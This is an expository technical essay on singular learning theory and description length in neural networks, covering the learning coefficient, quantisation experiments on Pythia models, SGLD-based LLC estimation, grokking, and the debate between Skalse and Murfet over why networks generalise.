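A weight has infinitely many digits, so the sender must round it. Suppose that each weight lies in a range of length one and that the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing $h$. Naming a grid point then takes $\log(1/h)$ nats. Rounding moves the weight by a random amount with variance $h^2/12$. If the loss has second derivative $\mu$ in that direction, the labels take $n\mu h^2/24$ more nats on average. The sum

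$$\log\frac1h + \frac{n\mu h^2}{24}$$

is smallest when $h = \sqrt{12/(n\mu)}$. Each weight therefore costs $\tfrac12\log n$ nats plus a constant, and $d$ weights cost $\tfrac d2\log n$, the same penalty as in BIC. With $\mu = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the best spacing is about 0.035. Halving it would add 0.69 nats to the name and save only 0.375 nats on the labels.

This code gives very long messages for large networks. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* that the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity when parameters outnumber examples. But *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had already reported that deep networks can compress their training data even when the message also encodes the parameters.

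### Shorter names for larger regions

A rectangular grid in parameter space wastes names on settings that give the same predictions, such as different incoming weights for a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Urdshals and colleagues place the grid on the predictions instead. They choose a finite set of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within divergence $\varepsilon$ of one of them. A grid point $p^*$ gets a name of length

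$$\log\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\mathrm{Vol}(W)$ is the volume of the whole parameter space and $V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of the parameters whose predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of $p^*$. If these parameters fill a quarter of the space, the name takes two bits. Such lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality when the regions do not overlap, and a careful choice of grid points keeps the effect of overlaps small.

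The *redundancy* $R_n$ is the number of extra nats compared with a sender who knows the true distribution $q$. Theorem 1 of Urdshals and colleagues states that there is a two-part code with

$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for a random term that does not grow with $n$.

To prove this, they let the sender find the distribution $\hat p$ that fits the data best, name the nearest grid point $p^*$, and encode the data with $p^*$. The redundancy then has two parts:

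$$R_n = \log\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{q(x_i)}{p^*(x_i)},$$

where each $x_i$ is a whole data point.

They set the tolerance to $\varepsilon = a/n$ for some constant $a$. By Watanabe's theory, $\hat p$ is about $1/n$ away from $q$ in divergence, so $p^*$ is too. Over $n$ examples, using $p^*$ instead of $q$ then increases the code length by a constant on average. The random variation around this average also stays bounded, because the variance of each log ratio is at most proportional to the divergence. The second part of the redundancy is therefore $O_p(1)$.

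The first part depends on the volume around $p^*$, which depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues show that this volume lies between two volumes around $q$ whose tolerances are constant multiples of $\varepsilon$. The volume law then gives $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, and the constant factors add only a constant to the logarithm.

A different tolerance would not improve the leading term. A much finer grid makes the names longer but shortens the encoded data by at most a constant, since $\hat p$ is about $1/n$ from the truth. If the tolerance is $g/n$, where $g$ grows with $n$, the name gets shorter by about $\lambda\log g$, but the data can take about $g$ more nats.

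With 10,000 examples and $a = 1$, the name of the quadratic parameter compared earlier takes 6.6 bits, and the name of the quartic parameter takes 3.3 bits. The quartic parameter has a shorter name because the sender can specify it less precisely.

The proof assumes that the data points are independent, that the model can match the true distribution, and that every distribution in the model gives every possible outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. For language, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating a whole context window, the text the network reads at once, as one data point. With windows of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the minimum probability can be no higher than $50{,}000^{-2048}$. The constant factors in the volume comparison depend on this minimum and could produce an error of up to about $22{,}000\,\lambda$ nats, while $\lambda\log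 n$ is only about $21\,\lambda$ nats for a billion windows. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that $\lambda\log n$ dominates for any realistic amount of text.

### A length, but not of a program

At leading order, $\lambda\log n$ is a description length, but the architecture determines the code. A description is short in this code when many parameter settings give nearly the same predictions. The code resembles Solomonoff's prior, but random weights replace the coin flips and the network replaces the universal machine.

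The code gives the same name to all programs that make the same predictions, so the short program and the voting program from the previous section share a name. The length of that name depends on the two programs' combined volume, which comes mostly from the voting program when there is enough data. We can give the programs separate lengths only by measuring volume within a neighbourhood of each, as the LLC does.

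Other repairs of description length use different codes. Yang, Shi and colleagues, whose block code appeared earlier, base the description length of trained weights on how often the training algorithm produces them on the given inputs. Weights that training often reaches therefore have short descriptions, even if they occupy little volume. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* keeps Kolmogorov complexity as the standard and looks for description-length objectives, with asymptotic guarantees, that transformers could be trained to minimise. These approaches can rank the same two networks differently because one depends on volume, one on the training algorithm and one on program length.

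### From volume to bits per weight

*Quantisation* is the usual way to shorten a network's weights in practice: it rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Urdshals and colleagues use the volume law to estimate how coarse the rounding can be. A grid with spacing $h$ divides the parameter space into cubes of volume $h^d$. If the whole cube around a trained parameter $w^*$ lies in the region where the loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$, rounding within that cube is safe. They replace this condition with the requirement that the cube's volume be no larger than the region's:

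$$h^d \le \varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ and $m$ now refer to the neighbourhood of $w^*$. The number of levels per weight, $n_q$, is proportional to $1/h$. Taking logarithms gives the number of bits per weight at the coarsest acceptable rounding:

$$\log_2 n_q^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

Replacing containment with volume is heuristic, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge, because a cube can have no more volume than the acceptable region and still stick out of it. For example, suppose there are two weights between $-1$ and $1$, with $K = w_1^2$ and $w_2$ unused, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The acceptable region is a strip of width 0.02 and length 2, with area 0.04. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, so $w_1$ can be 0.1 from its optimum, where the loss is a hundred times the tolerance. An efficient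 code would send $w_1$ precisely and leave out $w_2$, but a uniform grid gives both weights the same precision.

This problem does not disappear on fine grids. If $T$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over all the weights, rounding raises the loss by about $h^2T/24$ on average. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\log_2\frac1h = \frac12\log_2\frac1\varepsilon + \frac12\log_2\frac{T}{24}.$$

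On a fine uniform grid, the number of bits depends on how steep the loss is, not directly on the learning coefficient $\lambda$, so it can vary with $\lambda$ only to the extent that steepness does.

### Estimating λ by sampling

To test the relationship, Urdshals and colleagues had to estimate $\lambda$ for large transformers. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced uses the rate at which the integral from the free energy shrinks. Write $t$ for the factor that multiplies the loss. For large $t$,

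$$Z(t) = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-tK(w)}\,dw \approx \text{constant} \times t^{-\lambda}(\log t)^{m-1}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $\log t$ gives

$$t\,\langle K\rangle_t \approx \lambda - \frac{m-1}{\log t},$$

where $\langle K\rangle_t$ is the average of $K$ over parameters drawn with probability proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-tK(w)}$. So we can estimate $\lambda$ by wandering around near the optimum and recording how much the loss rises on average. For a trained parameter $w^*$, the estimator is

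$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\right],$$

with parameters drawn from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right\}.$$

The product $n\beta$ plays the role of $t$. The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a lower value lets the samples reach higher losses. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the samples are pulled back towards $w^*$. The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small downhill steps on random batches of data and adds Gaussian noise at each step.

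These settings can change the answer considerably. In a direction where the loss is exactly quadratic with second derivative $\mu$, ideal sampling gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

The correct value is $\tfrac12$ for every positive $\mu$, but the estimator gets close to it only when $\mu$ is much larger than $\gamma/(n\beta)$. For the Pythia language models, Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, so a direction with $\mu = 10$ adds only a quarter. For the language model Gemma 2 9B, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$ in sampling for related measurements. With those settings, a direction would add a quarter only if its second derivative $\mu$ were about 167. Estimates made with the two sets of settings would therefore count different directions, even in the same network.

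The temperature also matters when the multiplicity is above one. For $K = u^2v^2$ with both parameters between $-1$ and $1$, the true $\lambda$ is 0.5, but exact sampling without the pull gives 0.41 at $t = 10{,}000$ and 0.31 at $t = 30$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests the same function and also sets its practical target below 0.5 at $t = 10{,}000$.

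Real sampling adds further errors. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the SGLD estimator is probably biased, by an amount that depends on the step size, and leaves the size of the bias an open problem. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports having to tune the settings to make its estimates numerically stable.

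Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, because theorists have calculated their exact learning coefficients. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Two methods that adapt the step size to each weight were less sensitive to the overall step size than the others. They also ranked the networks correctly by learning coefficient at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This supports using the estimates to compare networks, although the methods may not rank transformers correctly.

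### The Pythia experiments

Pythia is a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints saved during training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable there. They estimated each LLC from four chains of 100 or 200 sampling steps, which took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor for the largest model.

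In the main experiment, they limited the weights to a range centred on zero, divided the range into $n_q$ equal intervals and rounded each weight to the nearest endpoint. They chose the range that minimised the loss after rounding. The critical $n_q$ was the smallest number at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the curves of loss against $n_q$ bent sharply around there. A rise of 0.5 nats per token is a large loss of quality, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40 per cent.

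Within each model, the critical $n_q$ increased with the estimated LLC, and straight lines fitted to the chosen checkpoints had $R^2$ values (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.98 or higher. Urdshals and colleagues left some of the plotted checkpoints out of the fits and do not give a rule for choosing which. They also dropped the checkpoint at step 90,000 for the 14- and 70-million-parameter models because the quantisation algorithm failed on them. The $R^2$ values therefore describe only stretches of training over which the relationship is close to linear.

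They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the networks:

| Method | What happened as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Critical $n_q$ rose, but straight lines fitted less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations | The networks mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model |
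| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | The networks mostly tolerated less noise |
| Adding noise of the same size to every weight | No simple trend, perhaps because the weights changed size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | The curves were too uneven to define a critical value |

The straight lines are a weaker test of the formula than they seem. Urdshals and colleagues plot the number of levels, but the formula predicts that its *logarithm* is linear in $\lambda$. A straight line and an exponential curve can look alike over a short range, so this mismatch alone does not refute the formula. However, the predicted and measured numbers of levels also disagree. At a tolerance of 0.5, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 1, so the formula gives $\lambda/d$ bits per weight. Since $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, this is at most half a bit, which is fewer than two levels.

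The formula would still predict far too small a change in the number of levels if we restored the constant it leaves out, which can add a fixed number of bits per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, and in the model with 6.9 billion parameters, an increase of 100 in $\lambda$ should multiply the number of levels by about 1.00000001. But the number of levels, $n_q$, must be even, so the smallest possible change is two levels. The experiments therefore support a link between the estimated LLC and sensitivity to rounding, but not the formula that motivated them.

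Training time could explain much of this link. Except in the smallest models, the LLC rose smoothly during training, and the graph of critical $n_q$ against training step looks much like the graph against LLC. Any other quantity that rises smoothly during training would also correlate with the critical $n_q$. A better test would compare networks that have the same training step and loss but different LLCs.

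Steepness is another possible explanation. For a quadratic loss, the estimator with these settings mainly counts directions whose second derivatives are well above 10, and rounding also does the most damage in those directions. The two measurements could therefore agree even if neither were close to the true $\lambda$, which is unknown for these models. Urdshals and colleagues call estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for networks with millions or billions of parameters. They present the correlation as a check that the estimates contain meaningful information about complexity, which is a weaker claim than saying they are accurate.

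A lower LLC does not mean a better network either, because the Pythia checkpoints also differ in loss. If further training raised $\lambda$ by 100 and lowered the loss by 0.01 nats per token, then for a million windows of 2,048 tokens, the description of the network would grow by about 1,400 nats and the encoded text would shrink by about 20 million nats. The later checkpoint would be more complex but give a much shorter total message.

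### Complexity during grokking

Researchers can compare complexity at nearly equal training loss in some small networks. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and starts to label new examples correctly only after many more training steps. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how compressible networks are before, during and after this change.

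DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, in which only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts. Each operation gives 12,769 equations. The networks saw 20 per cent of them for addition and multiplication, and 30 per cent for subtraction and division. Compressing the weights directly is almost uninformative, because most of the file is random detail left over from the starting weights and training noise. They therefore simplified the network first, searching for the combination of low-rank approximation and rounding that gave the smallest compressed file while changing the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance, which was 1 in the main experiments. Compressing the simplified network with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than compressing the weights directly.

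In networks trained with regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights), complexity rose as the network memorised the examples and fell as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. These results are more consistent than the Pythia results with the idea that generalising solutions are simpler than memorising ones, because here both kinds of solution fit the training examples.

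Part of the fall in complexity may come directly from the training method. DeMoss and colleagues designed a form of regularisation that adds noise to the weights, penalises high-rank matrices and keeps the weights small. Their measure gives a lower complexity to networks that still work when their weights are rounded and their rank is reduced. Networks trained with the standard penalty on large weights also grokked, which suggests that the special penalties are not essential. But when DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity using rounding alone, they could not detect the rise and fall in those networks on addition and subtraction. Whether complexity appears to fall can therefore depend on how good the compression is.

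None of the compressed networks was small enough for a useful guarantee. The bound that DeMoss and colleagues use depends on the square root of the ratio of complexity to twice the number of training examples. With 2,554 training equations for addition, the bound on the error rate drops below 1 only if the compressed network is smaller than about 5,000 bits, or roughly 600 bytes.

The compressed file size combines two kinds of simplicity. Rounding reduces it when the weights need little precision, which is the kind of simplicity $\lambda$ measures. Compressing with bzip2 reduces it further when the rounded weights contain repeated patterns, which a short program could also exploit. We therefore can't tell from a smaller file alone which kind of simplicity made it smaller.

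### λ at a finite precision

DeMoss and colleagues also measured how complexity changes with the tolerance, and summarised the results with curves of the form $a\log\varepsilon + b$. The volume law implies a curve of the same form for the name of a region, with a slope of $-\lambda$. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has proposed studying this slope at each level of precision, without taking the limit in which the tolerance goes to zero. In terms of volume, the learning coefficient at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

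$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{d\log V(\varepsilon)}{d\log\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a parameter has $K = w^4 + 0.01\,w^2$. Near zero the quadratic term dominates, so Watanabe's $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$, as for any regular parameter. But at a tolerance of 0.01, $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ is 0.26, close to the value of $\tfrac14$ for a pure quartic. It reaches 0.495 only when the tolerance is $10^{-6}$. A tiny quadratic term, such as a penalty on large weights, can therefore remove the degeneracy in the limit of zero tolerance while hardly changing the geometry at the precision the data allow.

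Vaintrob uses this to describe a network as a collection of circuits, parts that each contribute some information towards the answer. Suppose one circuit has a complexity of 10 nats and another has 100, and each reduces the error by a factor of $e^5$. As the precision goes from coarse to fine, the simpler circuit is the first whose error reduction justifies its complexity, and $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ is about 2 there. It rises to about 20 where the second circuit comes in. Vaintrob expects circuits that memorise individual examples to be the least efficient and so to appear only at the finest precision.

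This picture is heuristic. It assumes that the circuits supply independent information, and it ignores logarithmic factors. Vaintrob also warns that training does not add circuits in this order, because it seems to select circuits for small size rather than efficiency. In modular addition, for instance, the generalising circuits often appear only after most of the memorising ones.

Estimates of $\lambda$ from sampling already have a finite precision. Chen and Murfet (2025) proved that the temperature acts as a resolution setting on the loss landscape. For Pythia, the resolution is very coarse. With $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained network's, which is more than six times the tolerance used for quantisation. Repeating the estimate at several temperatures could show how $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ changes with $\varepsilon$,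 if the sampler is accurate at each temperature.

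## Is it the function or its implementation that must be simple?

Suppose one network adds numbers modulo 113 by looking up the answer in a table of all 12,769 sums, while another calculates it with a rule. If both always answer correctly, they compute the same function and have the same test error. How a network implements a function can therefore affect generalisation only by making training more or less likely to end at that function. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the complexity of functions explains why networks generalise, and that singular learning theory does not supply this explanation.

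### Skalse's objection

To illustrate the generalisation puzzle, Skalse considers a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to label handwritten digits well from 50,000 images. He contrasts this with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which we would expect to predict badly. (One reader replied that some polynomial regressions also improve as the degree rises beyond the point where they fit all the data.)

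Classical theory already guarantees that any well-behaved learner generalises with unlimited data, so Skalse sees little value in a theorem about what happens as $n$ goes to infinity. His more basic complaint is that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its *parameter-function map*, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including maps that lead to poor predictions, so they cannot explain why neural networks succeed where other singular models fail.

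Skalse's own explanation is that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function $f$ with probability very roughly $2^{-C(f)}$, and that gradient training behaves approximately like drawing weights at random until they fit the data. Training is therefore likely to find a function with a short description. He thinks low $\lambda$ is probably associated with simple functions in neural networks, but that once we assume this, the theory of $\lambda$ adds nothing to the explanation.

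### The polynomial example

To show that low $\lambda$ and simplicity can come apart, Skalse describes a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four:

$$f_\theta(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4.$$

The only data point is $x = 1$, $y = 1$, so the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit. Skalse says that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, even though the constant function is the natural guess.

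The calculation does not support this. Since $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution, we must first specify which inputs can occur. If only $x = 1$ can occur and the noise has variance one, then $K = \tfrac12(f_\theta(1) - 1)^2$. The parameter $\theta_1$ adds directly to $f_\theta(1)$, so near every perfect setting $K$ rises quadratically in exactly one direction. All five functions therefore have $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

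Suppose instead that the inputs take at least five different values, so that enough data would identify the polynomial. $K$ then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to $\lambda$ add up. A coefficient that must equal one contributes $1/2$, with multiplicity 1. A coefficient that must equal zero and is a product of $k$ parameters also contributes $1/2$, but with multiplicity $k$, as in the earlier case of $w_1^2w_2^2$. Adding these up gives:

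| True function | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 5/2 | 11 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 10 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 |
| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 8 |
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 7 |

The learning coefficients are all equal, but the multiplicities favour the constant function. At 10,000 examples, the constant function's leading penalty is 8.9 nats lower than that of $x^4$. Extra factors create free directions for both values of the coefficient. Five parameters can move in four directions while their product stays at one, and also while it stays at zero if one of them is held at zero.

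The prior volumes support the same conclusion. Suppose every parameter has a uniform prior between $-2$ and $2$, and a polynomial counts as close to a target if each coefficient is within 0.1 of the target's. The region close to the constant function is then about 17 times as large as the region close to $x^4$. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 51 times as large.

It is easy to build a model that does what Skalse intended, though, by using one parameter several times instead of multiplying different ones:

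$$f_\theta(x) = x^4 + \theta^3(1 - x^4).$$

Every value of $\theta$ fits the data point. The function is $x^4$ at $\theta = 0$ and $1$ at $\theta = 1$. If the true function is $x^4$, then $K$ is proportional to $\theta^6$ and $\lambda = 1/6$. If the true function is the constant, $K$ rises quadratically around $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. With the same uniform prior, a learner that has seen only the point $(1, 1)$ considers $\theta^3$ about 65 times as likely to be within 0.01 of zero as within 0.01 of one, so it guesses $x^4$. Swapping $1$ and $x^4$ in the formula reverses the preference.

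So the original example fails, but its conclusion still holds. A model can satisfy all of Watanabe's conditions and still favour the less plausible function on a small sample. Which function has the lower $\lambda$ depends on how the model is written down.

### What Murfet granted and what he did not

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet said he wasn't sure which polynomial had the lower learning coefficient, but he agreed that models of the kind Skalse wanted exist. He denied that this counts against the theory. The learning coefficient measures how complex a distribution is to represent with the parameters of a given model. It was never supposed to be a property of the distribution itself, as Kolmogorov complexity is (up to the choice of machine).

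He made this more concrete in 2025, in a discussion below Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea*. Suppose that we already have a parameter whose loss is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the best and want one within a smaller tolerance $\eta$. By the volume law, each halving of the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the name of the acceptable region. The whole refinement takes about

$$\lambda \log_2\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\eta}$$

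bits. With $\lambda = 40$, going from a tolerance of one thousandth to one millionth takes about 400 bits. The formula deliberately leaves out the cost of finding the first, roughly correct parameter. If the volume law holds between the two tolerances, the total is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{V(\eta)} = \log_2\frac{1}{V(\varepsilon_0)} + \lambda\log_2\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\eta}.$$

The dispute is largely about which of these terms matters. As data accumulate, $\eta$ shrinks like $1/n$ and the second term grows without limit, so it eventually determines the choice between solutions that fit equally well. The first term stays fixed, but with few examples it can be much larger than the second. It depends on the prior and the overall shape of the map, which Skalse says the theorems leave open.

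Murfet then split the generalisation puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all when, by criteria such as BIC, it should not. He thought singular learning theory came close to resolving this, apart from open questions about finite samples, gradient training and the technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people train them on. He said the theory reduces this to why the lowest achievable loss, $\lambda$ and the singular fluctuation $\nu$ are all small for these networks on natural data, and that he did not know the answer. The only results specific to neural networks he could list were for tanh, shallow ReLU and deep linear networks.

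Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He did not find the first part very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give every computable hypothesis some probability and would not worry about the number of parameters. He wanted an explanation of the second part, and thought the parameter-function map was a more direct way to get one than $\lambda$. Murfet accepted that some popular accounts had led readers to think the theory had settled the second part. He thought the theory's present value was in explaining sudden changes during training.

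Another commenter asked why this was a criticism, arguing that if networks learn functions with low learning coefficients and not functions with short programs, then singular learning theory is the better theory. Skalse correctly answered that a function has no learning coefficient until someone specifies an architecture, so "networks learn functions with low $\lambda$" cannot by itself predict which functions those are. But Skalse's complaint that the theory "abstracts away" from the parameter-function map goes too far, because $\lambda$ is calculated from that map. The theory lacks a calculation showing that, for realistic networks, functions which predict well have low $\lambda$.

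### How often does a random network compute a simple function?

Skalse's positive case relies on experiments by Ard Louis's group at Oxford. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that assign zero or one to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The prior probability of a function is

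$$P(f) = \Pr(\text{a network with random weights computes } f).$$

This counts all the implementations of $f$ together. To estimate the complexity of $f$, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and applied a measure from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression methods, which gives low values to strings with many repeated patterns. Call the result $\tilde C(f)$. Earlier work by the group had found that

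$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde C(f) + b}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$.

A correlation between simplicity and probability does not show that simplicity causes good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to weaken the networks' preference for simple functions while keeping the architecture fixed. They used ten-layer networks with tanh neurons, which respond almost in proportion to small inputs but level off at large ones. Drawing the weights from a wider bell curve pushes such a network into a chaotic regime, where complicated functions become more common. They compared standard deviations $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8 and estimated the prior from 100 million random networks.

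They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until every training label was correct and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing. Networks that started from $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors on simple targets than those that started from $\sigma_w = 8$, but both did badly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 random starts, the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks usually learned more complex ones.

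Even at $\sigma_w = 8$, random networks were strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is $2^{-128}$, so each of these functions turns up only about once in 30 trillion random networks. Such a bias isn't enough to make simple functions likely overall, because there are roughly $2^C$ functions of complexity $C$. If each has probability $2^{-C}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. This is close to what they found at $\sigma_w = 1$. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.8C}$, the totals would grow as $2^{0.2C}$, and functions with a complexity of 128 bits would together be about 50 million times as probable as those with complexity near zero.

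From the prior one can predict what training will find. If functions of complexity $C$ have an error rate of at least $\epsilon(C)$, then after $m$ random examples

$$P(C \mid \text{data}) \propto P(C)\,\big(1 - \epsilon(C)\big)^m.$$

Mingard and colleagues averaged the second factor over the five most accurate functions they found at each level of complexity. An error rate of one tenth makes this factor about 0.001 when $m = 64$. The predicted distributions followed the main trends of the distributions from actual training, for simple and complex targets and for both values of $\sigma_w$.

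The image experiments are less direct, because nobody can list the functions on images or calculate their probabilities. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes. Randomly initialised networks had higher ratios when $\sigma_w$ was 2 than when it was 1. When they corrupted a quarter and then half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the networks with the stronger preference for simple functions shrank. These results agree with the Boolean ones but do not test the formula.

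The second part of Skalse's explanation also has some support. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis compared two variants of stochastic gradient descent with approximate random sampling among the weights that fit the training data. They found that, on a Boolean target, the probability of obtaining a given function was similar under training and sampling, though they also mention cases where the two might diverge. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which Skalse co-authored, made the comparison on more datasets and architectures and found agreement to a first approximation.

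These experiments are evidence against using $\lambda$ alone to explain how well a network generalises from few examples. Changing $\sigma_w$ alters the prior over weights but not the parameter-function map. The learning coefficient at a given setting of the weights therefore stays the same, since a Gaussian prior of any width is positive everywhere. Yet generalisation from 64 examples changed a great deal. At this sample size, the difference must come from the terms that $\lambda\log n$ leaves out, or from gradient training starting in a different place.

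They do not establish the Kolmogorov account either. The measure $\tilde C$ only detects repetition that a simple compressor can find, so a pseudorandom table with a short generator would count as complex although its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The formula for $P(f)$ is an upper limit, which allows simple functions to be improbable. The coding theorem gives a limit of this form for any computable prior. The limit holds for $\sigma_w = 8$ as well as $\sigma_w = 1$, and for polynomials with rounded outputs as well as neural networks. Skalse's objection to Watanabe's theorems therefore applies to this theorem too. The explanation depends on the measurement that common architectures come close to the limit for many simple functions.

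### Adding up the implementations

The two accounts describe different sums over the same space of weights. Suppose that a function has several implementations, each in its own region of parameter space, and that they all fit the data equally well. The posterior weight of the function is the total of the weights of the regions. Leaving out the common loss term and the multiplicities, it is

$$Z_n(f) \approx \sum_i A_i\, n^{-\lambda_i},$$

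where $A_i$ collects everything about region $i$ that does not change with $n$, such as the prior density and the steepness of the loss.

As $n$ grows, the implementation with the lowest $\lambda_i$ eventually dominates the sum, although the constants $A_i$ can delay this, as they did for the voting program. A function's weight therefore behaves like the weight of whichever implementation contributes most to the sum, and that implementation can change with the amount of data.

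The number of implementations matters less than one might expect. A layer of 100 different neurons can be arranged in $100!$ orders, which together lower the free energy by 364 nats. This reduction does not grow with $n$ and is the same for every solution whose neurons in that layer are all different.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ has no effect in the Boolean experiments, because Mingard and colleagues count only whether the network's final label is right. Small changes to the weights usually leave all 128 labels unchanged, so each function occupies a region with positive volume. That volume does not shrink as the required accuracy increases, so the exponent in the volume law is zero. If two functions $f$ and $g$ both fit the training set, their relative probability stays at $P(f)/P(g)$ as data are added, for as long as both still fit. The coefficient becomes relevant when a network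 outputs probabilities, as a language model does, and fitting more data requires more precise probabilities. The Oxford group's prior is the volume of a solution at a fixed, coarse precision, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which that volume shrinks as precision increases.

This also explains how a function can be short to state but improbable under an architecture's prior. Chatterjee and Sudijono's prime-checking network, for example, has a short description only because their code has a symbol for repeated blocks. Under a prior that draws every weight independently, each copy of a block has to come out right separately. The same architecture may have a more probable way to recognise primes, perhaps even a table, but its probability would have no particular connection with the length of the program.

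Skalse also notes that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise very differently, while changing the optimiser usually has a smaller effect. The Kolmogorov complexity of a labelling of images does not depend on the architecture, so if architecture matters this much, $C(f)$ can only roughly capture which functions a network favours. Skalse accepts this, and suspects that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of simple logic gates.

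### Furman's effective programs

Zach Furman, a co-author of the paper that introduced the local learning coefficient, thinks simplicity should be measured at a level between weights and functions. In his view, training searches for a simple *effective program*, the computation that the weights carry out inside the fixed architecture. He compares the architecture to a programmable chip, a grid of generic logic blocks that an engineer configures as a particular circuit. Every configuration file has the same length, but the circuits can differ greatly in complexity because some leave many blocks unused. In a network, neurons that never fire and duplicate connections correspond to the unused blocks.

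Furman's main evidence comes from researchers who have traced how trained networks compute. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 can represent each number as an angle on a circle, add the angles with trigonometric identities, and pick the answer whose angle matches. In an image classifier, detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed a car detector. These examples show that training sometimes finds solutions built from reusable parts, but he acknowledges that clean results of this kind are too rare to show how often it does.

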